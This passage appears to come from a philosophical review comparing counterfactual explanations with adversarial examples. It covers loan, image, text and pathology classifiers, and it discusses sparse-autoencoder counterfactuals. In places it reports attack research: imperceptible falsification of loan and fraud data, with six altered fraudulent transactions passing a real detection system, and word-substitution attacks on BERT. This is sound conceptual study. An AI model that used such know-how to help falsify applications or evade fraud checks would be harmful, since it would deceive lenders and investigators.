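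Both problems also arose in their law-school example, although it has only three features. The first search relied too heavily on the grade average and returned impossible values for race, such as 2.02. Rescaling the features kept the grade averages within a normal range, but the search still returned race values of 0.1 or 0.2 until the researchers restricted race to 0 or 1. With both fixes and L1 distance, the grade averages did not change, and the explanations involved only the exam score and, for the black students, race.

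The repaired explanations are sparse and use valid values, but most are not actionable. For one black student with an exam score of 28, the explanation was that she would have had an average prediction if she had scored 33.5 and been white. Two other students already had above-average predictions, so their explanations described how much worse their exam scores could have been. Mc Grath and colleagues later recommended this second kind of explanation for successful loan applicants, to show them their safety margin.

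The explanation that mentions race is still useful because it is evidence that the model treats the student differently because of her race, which she could use to contest the decision. Verma and colleagues held that a recommendation should never change such a feature, but they also noted that a prediction that depends on such a feature reveals bias. A strict actionability requirement would have hidden this evidence, so in this case contesting a decision calls for different constraints than getting a better result next time.

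Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, rejected both of the proposed differences. They challenged the first by citing an attack by Su, Vargas and Sakurai that changes a single pixel, which they reported is enough in most cases to make a network give a wrong label. The change is as sparse as possible and a person can see it, yet it explains nothing. They agreed that sparse explanations are preferable, but concluded that sparsity alone does not make an explanation. Wachter and colleagues had themselves cited the one-pixel attack when they wrote that most attacks change many variables, and Verma and colleagues named such attacks as an exception.

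Counterfactual explanations don't have to be sparse either, at least in practice. Mc Grath and colleagues computed counterfactuals for 5,000 home-equity loan applications with 22 features each, using the L1 distance that Wachter and colleagues recommended. The counterfactuals changed an average of 1.5 features for one type of model but 8.9 for a neural network. An applicant would struggle to remember nine changes, let alone make them, but Mc Grath and colleagues still called the results counterfactual explanations. Sparsity is better understood as a standard for judging counterfactual explanations than as part of their definition.

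Browne and Swift disputed the second difference, pointing out that adversarial images can still fool a model after someone prints them and photographs the prints with a poor camera. They also asked why a manipulated image should count as impossible when people see so many of them. They conceded that such specific patterns of noise are unlikely to occur by chance.

This reply succeeds if "possible world" is read literally, because a printed picture exists. It is weaker if "possible" means likely to occur in the data the model is supposed to handle, because a physically real image can still be unlike anything a camera would record unless someone had planted it. On this second reading, counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples differ in plausibility, but some attack methods also enforce plausibility.

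Attacks need not be imperceptible, just as explanations need not be sparse. One well-known attack, which Freiesleben mentions, is a plainly visible sticker that makes an image model output "toaster" whatever is next to it.

### Attacks on tabular data

Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, considered how an attacker could falsify a loan application without being noticed. They argued that most people can tell what a photograph shows and whether it looks altered, but judging a table of figures takes expertise. An expert will concentrate on the figures that matter most, such as income, so the attacker should leave those alone and falsify a less important one, such as the number of pets.

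*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) makes the seemingly opposite point that people notice changed values in a table more readily than changed pixels. Both points can be true, because a loan officer would see the difference at once if she could compare the true and false forms, but she normally has only the false one.

LowProFool, the method of Ballet and colleagues, multiplies the change in each feature by a weight before measuring the length of the overall change, as in the last row of the table above. Features that an expert would check get higher weights. Mc Grath and colleagues also used weights, but to favour changes to the features most closely related to the outcome, so that explanations would need fewer changes. For logistic regression, this reduced the average number of changed features from 4.9 to 4.0. Both teams based their weights on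 simple statistical measures of how strongly each feature relates to the outcome. They therefore used similar information to steer the attack away from the important features and the explanation towards them, which is good evidence that purpose affects the result. Someone who thinks the two are the same would reply that a list of weights is just another setting.

On four sets of credit data, LowProFool changed the model's decision in 86% to 97% of cases, compared with almost 100% for DeepFool. Its changes were on average 1.7 times as long as DeepFool's in plain L2 distance, but 20% to 60% shorter by the weighted measure. DeepFool ignores the weights, so the weighted comparison was likely to favour LowProFool. A more serious limitation is that no experts took part, and the researchers assumed that experts would check the features that correlate most with the outcome. On one data set, the average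 weighted change was also nearly four times the distance between an applicant and the most similar other applicant, which is not a small change.

Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, went further in adopting the constraints usually placed on explanations. They adapted three existing attacks to the German Credit data, treating high-risk applications as frauds. At first every attack failed because the software used a risk threshold of 0.5, while the model accepted only applicants who scored below 0.192. With the right threshold all three always succeeded, but up to 87% of the values they produced were unrealistic, such as a fraction in a yes-or-no field. The researchers corrected these to the nearest permitted value, much as Wachter and colleagues had restricted race to 0 or 1. They also prevented changes to age, credit history, guarantors,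 and personal status and sex, which is the same kind of rule as an actionability constraint. The attacks still succeeded every time.

Cartella and colleagues then used a distance measure that discouraged changes to the fields an investigator would probably check. In one attack, the total number of changes to such fields fell from 592 to 214. Here too, the researchers assumed that investigators would mainly check 10 of the 20 features. Their test on a real fraud detection system did not depend on this assumption. They submitted 44 altered fraudulent transactions, and the system accepted six without sending them to a human.

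One attack on the credit data changed a single field, the status of the applicant's checking account. This lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127 and turned a rejection into an acceptance. If presented to the applicant, this change would be a sparse counterfactual explanation with valid values, but the same information would also be useful to a fraudster.

### Whether a purpose can define a class of objects

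Freiesleben argues that none of these requirements can define the two concepts, because they depend on what a particular person wants. Someone may ask for a counterfactual to deceive the system, and so want a change that nobody notices. An attacker may want a realistic input because it is less likely to arouse suspicion, and an engineer may use either counterfactuals or adversarial examples to find faults in a model. He thinks a proper definition must be "independent of the agent's intentions" and give conditions that the object must meet. He accepts Mc Grath and colleagues' contrast between explaining and flipping, but considers it a difference in presentation.

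Some experimental evidence supports separating the result of a search from the purpose of the method. *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) compares recourse and attack algorithms on common data sets, counting a result as adversarial if the model's new answer is wrong. The choice of model and distance function often mattered more than the kind of algorithm. This is evidence against sorting inputs by the field their method came from, but it fits the claim that constraints affect the result.

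A defender of the purpose view can answer that many ordinary concepts depend partly on use. A stone becomes a tool when someone cracks nuts with it, while an identical stone beside it is not a tool. Similarly, a train ticket is evidence if it bears on where a suspect was. Tools and evidence exist even though chemical analysis cannot be expected to identify them. "Explanation" and "attack" may likewise describe what people do with an alternative input.

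Freiesleben's own definitions also depend partly on people's aims. He defines a counterfactual explanation as a presentation of a counterfactual in a form that a human can understand, and he lets the attacker decide how close an adversarial example must be to the original. He could reply that the counterfactual itself, the list of numbers behind the explanation, involves no audience. He would then be classifying the numbers, while his opponents classify how people use them.

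If the concepts depend on use, the same input can be both a counterfactual explanation and an adversarial example. A bank might truthfully tell an applicant that he would have got the loan with two more pets. If he then reapplies and falsely claims to have them, he is using the bank's explanation as an attack. The purpose view can describe this case without contradiction, but a bank that has only the second application form cannot tell which kind of input it has received. It would have to check whether the applicant really has the pets.

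## The view that they differ in whether the inputs have meaning

Browne and Swift argue that the same calculation produces counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples, and that the real difference is whether the changed features mean something to the person who receives the result. If they don't, the result doesn't explain the decision. A loan applicant who learns that he would have got the loan if he had owned two more pets may find the rule absurd, but he can follow the explanation because he knows what a pet is. He would learn nothing from new brightness values for several thousand pixels.

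### The argument

Browne and Swift start from the formal equivalence of searching for a counterfactual explanation and searching for an adversarial example. Yet loan counterfactuals seem to offer a way to explain a network's decisions to anyone, whereas a photograph that gets a confident wrong label after an invisible change makes the same kind of network look inexplicable. Browne and Swift call this gap the "explanatory divide". They reject distance and realism as reasons for it and conclude that it must come from the meaning of the changed features.

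Browne and Swift argue by elimination, so their argument depends on having considered every possible difference. They ruled out the two that Wachter and colleagues had proposed, but did not consider whether the model's new answer is correct, which Freiesleben regards as the main difference.

Browne and Swift use "meaning" for the relation between a sign and what it stands for. "Income" on a loan form stands for something that the bank and the applicant both understand. This emphasis on the listener fits the work of Tim Miller, a researcher in explainable AI, who concluded from psychology and the social sciences that people adapt explanations to what the listener is likely to understand. A feature can have meaning without being a good reason for the decision. For example, a counterfactual that shows that a hiring model relies on age still explains the decision to the candidate.

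A single pixel is different. If someone hears that a network would not have called her photograph a building if one pixel had been redder, she can neither accept that reason nor dispute it. She would look for things such as windows and walls, which are spread over many pixels and fall in different places in each photograph. Browne and Swift thought that changing pixels would not reveal such things, however many pixels changed.

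Much of the appeal of deep networks is that they can work from raw data such as pixels. Browne and Swift therefore concluded that explaining these networks requires interpreting their hidden layers, the intermediate values computed between input and output. They imagined a picture that a network labels "building". Hidden neuron 41435, which generally responds to hubcaps, has a value of 0.32, and with a value of 0.87 the label would have been "car". The search for a counterfactual would be the same as for a loan decision, but it would change the value for hubcaps instead of the pixels. In 2020 nobody could reliably interpret hidden neurons in this way. Chris Olah and colleagues had found a neuron that responded to many kinds of sports ball, but also one that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

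### Attacks on tables and explanations of images

One of Freiesleben's two kinds of counterexample is attacks on tabular data, where every feature has a meaning. He argues that if meaning were the crucial difference, researchers who attack such models could use counterfactual methods, yet Ballet and colleagues developed a new method. This inference is weak because the need for a new method came from the purpose of the attack, which had to avoid changing the features that an expert would check.

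A bigger problem for the view is that some attacks make changes anyone can understand. Cartella and colleagues, for example, got a risky credit application accepted by changing only the status of the checking account. Browne and Swift could answer that this is a counterfactual explanation that a fraudster happens to use, but then their view no longer covers everything that security researchers call an adversarial example. It is more convincing as an account of why some alternative inputs explain a decision and others don't, which was their original question.

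Freiesleben's other counterexample is images. He cites a method by Goyal and colleagues that uses images from another class to find the regions that shift a classification, and one by Poyiadzi and colleagues that limits the paths a change may take. Both seem to give meaningful explanations without using any concepts from inside the network. Similarly, when a search reshaped the 6 into a 5, it changed pixels, but the engineer saw a stroke.

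A search over pixels can find something meaningful, at least in simple pictures, and Browne and Swift were wrong to rule this out. Their view still holds if it applies to the change as a whole rather than to each pixel. Fifty pixels in a row can form a stroke that the engineer recognises, even though a single pixel means nothing to her. Freiesleben agrees that the difference is "semantic in nature", although he ties it to the true label.

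### Swapping synonyms

A text classifier's features can be words, which all have meanings. A word-substitution attack replaces words with near-synonyms until the classifier's output changes. Suppose a classifier rates a film review as negative, but replacing "dull" with "tedious" makes the rating positive. We could tell the reviewer that her review would have counted as positive if she had written "tedious". This has the form of a counterfactual explanation, and the change is sparse, realistic and in plain English, but it would baffle her as much as a change to a pixel would.

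*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) tested such attacks on several classifiers, including BERT, a widely used language model. On every data set, BERT kept a higher accuracy under attack than WordCNN, a simpler network, and the attack had to change a larger share of the words. The study also automatically scored how similar the altered text was in meaning to the original. The share of words changed accounted for 94% of the variation in this score in text classification, and 97% in tasks about whether one sentence follows from another.

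*BERT is Robust!* (2021) asked online workers to judge the substitutions made by four attacks, because an automatic score cannot settle whether people would find the meaning unchanged. For each attack, the workers rated 100 word pairs without context and another 100 with the surrounding text. A high automatic similarity score did not guarantee a similar meaning. Some attacks took their candidates from a language model's guesses at a missing word. These often failed to keep the meaning unless the attack also checked that the words were similar, since "great" fits the gap in "the film was ___" as well as "dull" does. Another attack used synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. Its ratings dropped when the workers saw the context, because the synonym often matched a different sense of the word.

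Some apparent synonym attacks are therefore ordinary changes of meaning. If "great" replaces "dull" and the rating becomes positive, the reviewer will understand why. The swaps that do preserve meaning remain a problem for Browne and Swift, because they show that a change to meaningful features can still produce an adversarial example. A defender could say that each word has a meaning but the difference between them has none, or none that matters to the rating. That is a reasonable reply, but it requires judging which differences should matter, which is close to judging whether the model's new answer is right.

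### Whether people can read adversarial images

Freiesleben reads Browne and Swift as claiming that nobody can convey an adversarial image in terms a person would understand. Psychologists have tested a related assumption, that people cannot see what the machine has detected. For *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments using five sets of images. They told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and in most experiments asked them to guess the answers.

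Two of the sets contained patterns that a network confidently labels as objects although they look like nothing in particular, such as a golden blob that it labels "bagel". The other three contained altered versions of real things: handwritten digits with up to 14% of their pixels changed, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with a new surface texture, such as an orange that a network labels "power drill".

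Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants beat chance, which was between 81% and 98% in each experiment. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this is a poor measure of how often people agree with the machine. In the two experiments with 48 possible labels, anyone who matched the machine on at least two of the 48 pictures counted as agreeing with it, and so did half of those who matched it on one. By this rule, about 45% of participants would count as agreeing with the machine if they all guessed at random. None of the 335 participants in these experiments matched it on as many as half of the pictures. The table compares the original figures with the average agreement that Dujmović and colleagues calculated from the same data.

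| Images | Choice | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Patterns | 48 labels, guessing the machine's | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns | 48 labels, asked "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static | Eight images for each label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
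| Altered digits | Nine digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Retextured objects | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 60% | 50% |

Dujmović and colleagues ran five experiments of their own. In one, participants chose between the machine's label and three others. With random alternatives, they picked the machine's label 49.8% of the time, against 25% by chance. Agreement fell to 28.5% when the researchers chose alternatives that shared an obvious feature with the picture. For example, the alternatives for a fluorescent orange curve that the machine labelled "volcano" were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The drop suggests that people had been using colour and shape to rule out unlikely labels. In another experiment, with newly made static images, participants did no better than chance on any image.

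These new experiments all used patterns or static, whereas a counterfactual explanation starts from a real case, so the most relevant evidence is the altered digits, photographs and objects in the last three rows. Agreement on the digits was only slightly above chance. It was much higher for the photographs, but the creators of that attack had already noticed that the patch sometimes looks like a miniature of the target. The task is easy for a participant who sees a tiny milk can in the corner of a picture of a train. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the well-known altered panda, which a network labels "gibbon" after tiny changes to every pixel. They thought the limits of human eyesight might be the reason, and noted that some changes of this kind are too small to alter any pixel on a monitor.

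Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested changes closer to the panda's. In their clearest experiment, 389 participants saw two versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked. The researchers had altered one version towards one class, such as "cat", and the other towards a second class, such as "truck". Participants had to say which looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed something else, such as an omelette. When no pixel changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, they chose the version altered towards the class in question 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. A neural network that had not been used to make the changes did so 85.3% of the time. With changes of up to 16, the effect on people grew, but they still made few errors when they had to name what was in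 a picture.

Even very small adversarial changes can therefore carry information that affects people, so the claim that they mean nothing to a human observer is too strong. But people can be affected by a change without understanding it. Someone who picks the more cat-like omelette slightly more often than chance may have no idea how the two pictures differ. In all of these experiments, participants chose from options that the researchers supplied. None had to describe the change or use it to predict how the classifier would treat another picture, which would better test whether an adversarial image can work as an explanation.

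### Counterfactuals made from internal features

Browne and Swift's prediction about hidden layers is now easier to test. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the first network's hidden values as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary without labels, and researchers then work out what each feature stands for, often by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Work from 2025 and 2026 supports part of the prediction. Searches over these features can produce changes that people recognise, but changing a named feature may not produce an understandable change.

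*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) uses a different way of finding concepts and contains an example similar to the one about hubcaps. A classifier labelled a photograph "driveway" with 69% confidence. The researchers changed the hidden values to replace the road with a building, without making a new picture, and the label became "apartment building" with 22% confidence. When they instead replaced the building already in the photograph with an aeroplane, the label became "runway" with 57% confidence. These explanations are easy to follow, but they come from one photograph, and the researchers swapped whole objects instead of looking for the smallest change.

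*TimeSAE* (2026) describes a search for time-series models that selects some of the autoencoder's concepts and adjusts them step by step until the model's output is close enough to the target. Attackers use the same procedure on pixels. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) builds the classifier around human-readable concepts from the start, so their meaning doesn't have to be discovered afterwards, but this does not help to explain an existing network.

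The best evidence from human judges comes from cancer diagnosis. In *SCALE*, Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on 141 million tiles from tissue images. To explain a classifier's decision, their method finds the feature most strongly associated with the opposite diagnosis, shifts the hidden values of selected tiles towards typical examples of that feature, and uses an image generator to show the result. In healthy colon tissue, changing about 50 tiles raised the average predicted probability of a tumour from 0.02 to 0.72.

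Six pathologists then assessed 30 cases, with two pathologists per case, without knowing which images the method had made. In 58 of 60 assessments, they found the changed image more typical of the intended diagnosis than the original. In 55 of 60, they rated it more plausible than the results of two simpler versions of the method. One of these versions changed a single feature, as in Browne and Swift's example, and often produced visible artefacts or unintended changes. The pathologists were judging the appearance of the tissue, not whether they now understood the classifier.

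Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, checked whether changes to internal features survive being turned into pictures. They approximated a classifier by a weighted sum of features from a public dictionary of 6,144. They pushed one feature at a time to the edge of its normal range and noted when this changed the approximation's prediction. An image generator then turned the changed values into a picture, which the real classifier labelled. Finally, they confirmed that the intended feature had changed in the picture.

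For a classifier that tells fireboats from lifeboats, a feature for water jets produced 444 flips in the approximation, of which 92 passed every check. The researchers had deliberately made the classifier depend on water jets, so water jets were the right explanation. A feature automatically named "hertfordshire" produced 309 flips, of which only 4 passed. Some of the failures may be due to the approximation or the image generator. But Browne and Swift thought an explanation might be able to stop at the hidden values, and such an explanation could have included all 309 flips.

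Feature names can also mislead. In a classifier for railway cars, the feature called "tracks" stood for a view along receding rails, often with no car in sight, and the one called "bin" altered the body of the car. Bender and colleagues describe their method as "a lens, not a source of semantics", because it can only display the features in the dictionary. *SAEExplainer* (2026) found similar errors in the labels of a language model's features. One feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles, so a counterfactual explanation that used the old label would have been easy to understand but false.

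Even with correct labels, the more meaningful features that a sparse autoencoder finds would have adversarial examples. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that small changes to a language model's input can manipulate which concepts the autoencoder appears to detect.

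## The view that adversarial examples must be errors

In *Counterfactual Explanations & Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) argued that the crucial difference between the two is that the model must get an adversarial example wrong, while a counterfactual explanation can lead to a right or a wrong answer. For example, an edited film review would be adversarial if replacing "dull" with "tedious" made a classifier change its rating to a wrong one. The heavily revised version published in 2022 adds a smaller difference: a counterfactual has to be as close as possible to the original input, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough.

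### The definitions

Freiesleben starts from a fixed classifier *f*, an original input *x* and a distance function *d*, and defines four kinds of input:

- An alternative to *x* is any input *x′* with *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*).
- An ε-alternative is an alternative with *d*(*x*, *x′*) < ε, where ε is a limit that someone has to choose.
- A counterfactual is an alternative at the smallest possible distance from *x*.
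- An adversarial is an ε-alternative that the classifier gets wrong, so that *f*(*x′*) differs from the true label of *x′*.

The true label often comes from human experts. Some inputs have no true label, because the experts disagree or the input is too unrealistic to judge. By these definitions, such inputs can be counterfactuals but not adversarial examples.

On this view, the model must misclassify the changed input. If someone redraws a 3 as a 9 and the classifier labels it a 5, the redrawn image is misclassified even though its true label has changed. If a bank's model wrongly refuses a reliable applicant, and a small change to her application gets her the loan, the changed application is not an adversarial example, because the new decision is correct.

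All four definitions are about lists of numbers. A counterfactual explanation presents a counterfactual in a form that a human can understand, while an adversarial example simply depicts an adversarial. For a table of features, the presentation can be a sentence that gives only the features that changed and by how much, such as "If your salary had been €1,000 higher, you would have got the loan." For an image, showing the picture is enough. Freiesleben also defines a contrastive explanation, which contrasts the original with any alternative, however distant.

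People often want a particular new class, and this affects counterfactuals and adversarial examples differently. Suppose a poor applicant wants the bank to accept him as a premium client with better terms. The closest input that achieves this may be much farther from his own than the closest one that gets him an ordinary loan, in which case it is not a counterfactual in the basic sense. An adversarial example aimed at a particular class is still an adversarial example, as long as ε stays the same.

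### How the two sets overlap

The two-feature loan model shows how the definitions divide up the alternatives. The applicant, who earns €28,000 and has one pet, is one point short of approval. Suppose that people in fact repay if they earn at least €29,000, whatever pets they have. With L1 distance and ε set at 2.5, three ways of getting the loan come out as follows:

| Change | Distance | Would repay | Counterfactual | Adversarial |
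|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 more salary | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 more pets | 2 | No | No | Yes |
| €3,000 more salary | 3 | Yes | No | No |

An input can also be both a counterfactual and an adversarial example. If people needed €30,000 to be able to repay, the rise of €1,000 would still be the smallest change that leads to approval, but the approval would be a mistake. The two sets therefore overlap in the closest alternatives that are misclassified and lie within ε, and neither set contains the other. If ε is smaller than the distance to the nearest alternative, there are no adversarial examples.

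Later papers often give a simpler account. Pawelczyk and colleagues say Freiesleben suggests that adversarial examples are a subclass of counterfactual explanations, and *Counterfactual Training* describes them as the subset that achieves misclassification. This fits the 2020 draft, whose appendix offers a formal proof of the subset claim. The published version warns against that conclusion, because an adversarial need not be as close as possible. Freiesleben is partly responsible for the confusion, since his closing discussion still calls adversarials special cases of "(more distal) misclassified counterfactuals", even though his own definition requires counterfactuals to be as close as possible.

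The subset claim holds under other definitions. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* requires both counterfactuals and adversarial examples to be minimal changes, and requires adversarial examples to also be misclassified. This makes adversarial examples a subset of counterfactuals, but it excludes attacks that change the input more than necessary. In *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues instead keep Freiesleben's definition of an adversarial but let a counterfactual be any alternative within ε. Every adversarial is then also a counterfactual, and they call the remaining counterfactuals, which the model classifies correctly, "non-adversarial recourse".

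### The perfect classifier

Freiesleben's main argument is against the claim by Wachter and colleagues that an adversarial perturbation is a counterfactual under another name. An image classifier that gives the true label to every image that has one would still have counterfactuals. For a picture of a 3, for example, a search could find a similar-looking 9. But the classifier would have no adversarial examples, because no altered picture could make it give a wrong label, so the two concepts must be different.

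The same search can find both counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples, but this does not affect the argument. Freiesleben compares them to local maxima and minima, which are different things even though a search for points where a curve is level will find both.

The closest alternative to the 3 might be a picture halfway between a 3 and a 9, which people would refuse to call either, rather than a clean 9. The argument still holds in that case, because a picture with no true label cannot be misclassified.

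The premise that adversarial examples must be errors is harder to defend, because it is the point in dispute. Under the definition in *DeepFool*, which does not require an error, the perfect classifier has many adversarial perturbations, including the change that turns the 3 into a 9. Someone who accepts that definition can agree with every fact in the example and still hold that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are the same concept.

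Freiesleben supports the premise by arguing that nobody would call a correctly classified input adversarial, since it gives an attacker nothing to use. This appeal to how people use the word is fairly strong. A security team would not be alarmed if its classifier labelled a picture of a 9 as a 9, even if the picture had been altered from a 3. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could leave the true label out of their definition because they used changes too small to alter what a photograph shows, so any departure from a correct label is an error. This shortcut fails for the perfect classifier, and most people seem to judge that case by whether there is an error rather than by the definition.

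If error is so important, we need to explain why a search that never uses the true labels finds errors so reliably in images. Freiesleben argues that the training images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, and that images of different classes are usually far apart. An input that is close to one image but gets a different label is therefore likely to be unlike anything the classifier has seen, and the classifier is unreliable on such inputs. By contrast, loan models have fewer features, which depend on each other in simpler ways, and their designers can build in more background knowledge. Searches on such data also tend to change few features and often have to stay near real cases. Freiesleben leaves open whether a better distance function for images would produce fewer errors, but he doubts that it would solve the problem, because many adversarial images look almost identical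 to the originals and any sensible distance function would count them as close.

### The argument for the closest input

A counterfactual has to be as close as possible because of the link between counterfactuals and causes. A change that is larger than necessary still shows one way to get a different decision, but parts of it may have no effect. Freiesleben's example is a loan model that ignores gender. Suppose the closest alternative for a woman who was refused a loan is a higher salary, and a slightly more distant one combines that higher salary with a change of gender. If the bank gives her the second one, she learns that she would have got the loan if she had earned more and been a man. This is true of the model, but it makes gender look like a cause of the refusal. It would also mislead an engineer who was checking the model for bias.

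The example supports a weaker requirement than the one Freiesleben draws from it. To exclude idle changes, it is enough to require that undoing any part of the change would lose the new decision. In the two-feature loan model, buying two more pets meets this condition, because one would not be enough. It is still not a counterfactual by Freiesleben's definition, because its L1 distance is twice that of the pay rise. He describes the closest input as showing what was necessary for a different decision, but in this model the pay rise is not necessary, because buying two more pets would also change the decision.

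Under some distance functions, even the closest input can include changes that don't affect the model's output. The shortest way to an approval under L∞ raises both the salary and the number of pets by 0.67 units. Because L∞ counts only the largest change, a third feature that the model ignores could also change by up to 0.67 units, and the resulting input would still tie for closest. L1 and L2 rule out such changes because every additional change increases the distance.

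Many accepted methods do not look for the closest input. *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) describes several. DiCE, a widely used method, returns a varied set of counterfactuals to give people a choice. Another method favours results close to prototypes, or plausible examples. The simplest picks the nearest case with the desired output from a given set, such as the training data, and that case will usually lie well beyond the decision boundary. Leemann and colleagues relaxed the definition for this reason, arguing that a more distant input is still valid advice, though possibly not the best.

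Freiesleben could bring some of these methods under his definition by building their extra requirements into the distance function, so that an implausible input counts as far away. But his distance function has to be symmetric, with the distance from *x* to *x′* the same as the distance back, so it cannot express the rule that people get older but never younger. A varied set will also include inputs that are not the closest, unless several tie. These methods still produce what he calls contrastive explanations, which can present any alternative in contrast to the original.

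He treats closeness as less important. An explanation based on a slightly more distant input may still be useful, he says, whereas a correctly classified input is no longer an attack. Still, he warns against borrowing attack methods that take a step along the slope of the model's score, because they do not guarantee the closest input for an explanation. He has a similar worry about surrogate models, which are simpler models that attackers train to imitate one they cannot inspect. An explanation worked out on a surrogate may be false of the real model, even though attacks worked out that way often succeed.

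### Inputs without a known true label

Applying the error criterion requires knowing the true label of an input generated by a search. This is easy for an invisible change to a photograph, because the picture still shows the same thing. It is much harder for a loan application, where an extra €1,000 a year may or may not be enough for someone who would have defaulted to repay. Freiesleben acknowledges that true labels can be expensive or impossible to obtain, and that attack methods generally do not guarantee an error.

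Leemann and colleagues had to simulate the true labels. They imagined a bank where a model scores applications and a panel of experts makes the final decision, which they treated as the true label. To stand in for the panel, they set aside part of each data set and gave every new input the majority label of the five most similar cases there, comparing only selected features. They relabelled the model's training data in the same way. Whether a result counted as adversarial therefore depended on this procedure, and using different features or a different number of similar cases might have given different answers.

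Even so, the experiment shows that classifying results by whether they are errors can give a different division than classifying them by which field their method comes from. On four data sets about credit, law school grades and reoffending, DiCE and one of the three attacks usually produced the largest share of correctly classified results. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack often produced a larger share than the search of Wachter and colleagues. This is probably because the attacks tended to move farther from the original, which makes the true label more likely to change as well. If only errors count as adversarial examples, attack algorithms applied to tabular data often produce results that are not adversarial examples.

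Browne and Swift raise the more basic problem that some decisions may have no true label. If a model predicts that a picture shows a tennis ball, or that a house will sell for $1 million, people can check the answer independently. But when an institution uses a model to decide on loans, jobs or bail, they argue, the model's output is the decision, and "there is no independent ground truth outside the algorithmic decision". If they are right, a loan model could never be wrong, so an applicant who gets a loan by claiming two extra pets would not have produced an adversarial example by Freiesleben's definition, even though he uses this case to illustrate it.

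Browne and Swift are right if the label means "gets the loan", because the bank's decision makes that true, but wrong if it means "will repay", which is a prediction that can fail. In one of the data sets that Leemann and colleagues used, applicants count as bad risks if they fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years of opening the account, and the bank's decision alone doesn't make that true or false. The bank never finds out, though, whether the people it refused would have repaid. Two people with identical application forms may also behave differently, so the true label of a form can at most be the more likely outcome.

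"Deserves a loan" depends on a standard, such as the bank's lending policy or a judgement about fairness. Experts can say that the model has departed from the standard, but a critic can reject the standard itself. An approval could be correct if the label means "will repay" but wrong if it means "deserves a loan", for example if the applicant will repay only by going without food. Leemann and colleagues use the experts' verdict as the true label, which is closer to "deserves" than to "will repay". In their formal description, the experts see the model's score before they decide, so replacing the model could change some of the true labels. An error criterion is unclear until one of these meanings is chosen, so researchers who report how many of their results are adversarial should say which one they used.

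False information is a further difficulty for this view. Suppose a loan model is right about every truthful application, and someone who earns €28,000 reports €40,000. The model approves the loan. That is the correct label for the numbers it received, since people who really earn €40,000 repay. By Freiesleben's definition this is not an adversarial example, but the bank has lent money to someone who will not repay it. His claim that nobody can fool a perfect classifier is convincing for pictures, where people label the same picture that the model receives. It fails for application forms, unless the true label depends on the applicant rather than the form.

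### A criterion based on the progress of the search

*Counterfactual Training* uses a rival criterion that does not depend on whether the model's answer is right. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues start from an ordinary input and move it step by step towards another class. Once the model's probability for that class reaches a set threshold, the result is a "mature" counterfactual and serves as an explanation. Inputs from earlier in the search are "nascent". The adversarial example is the nascent input that has changed most without any single feature moving by ε or more. The researchers note that this departs from Freiesleben's criterion, and cite Szegedy and colleagues, who describe an adversarial attack as an imperceptible, non-random change.

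Besides saving a second search, the rule lets the researchers avoid finding true labels. They need a correct label to train a model on a changed input, so they reuse the original input's label, assuming that a change smaller than ε never changes the true label. They therefore use the size of the change in place of the error that Freiesleben requires.

The rule has two gaps as a definition. A nascent counterfactual need not have changed the model's output, so it may not be an alternative. And if a model is very fragile, the search may reach the probability threshold before any feature has moved by ε. The result then counts as both an adversarial example, because the change is small, and an explanation, because the search has converged. The altered photographs that made adversarial examples famous are of this kind.

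The table applies both criteria to five cases. It assumes that ε is small for the search and large enough in Freiesleben's definition to include every case. Any of these inputs that changes the model's label is also a counterfactual in his sense if no other alternative is closer.

| Case | Error criterion | Search criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph that gets a wrong label after an invisible change | Adversarial | Fits both descriptions |
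| 0 with stray dots, which the model reads as a 5 | Adversarial | Explanation |
| 6 redrawn as a 5, which the model reads as a 5 | Not adversarial | Explanation |
| Photograph that keeps its correct label after an invisible change | Not adversarial | Adversarial |
| Rise of €50 that gets a borderline applicant a loan she will repay | Not adversarial | Fits both descriptions |

The dotted 0 counts most clearly against the search criterion. The dots are easy to see and the values of the changed pixels differ greatly from the originals, but the model is clearly wrong and a fraudster could profit from the picture. In the fourth case nobody has fooled the model, although the input may still be useful for training. The €50 rise shows that a tiny change can be a good explanation if the applicant was close to the decision threshold. Freiesleben's definition handles all three cases better. However,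 a computer can apply the search criterion thousands of times without asking anyone for a label, which Freiesleben's definition does not allow.

### Defining error by its causes

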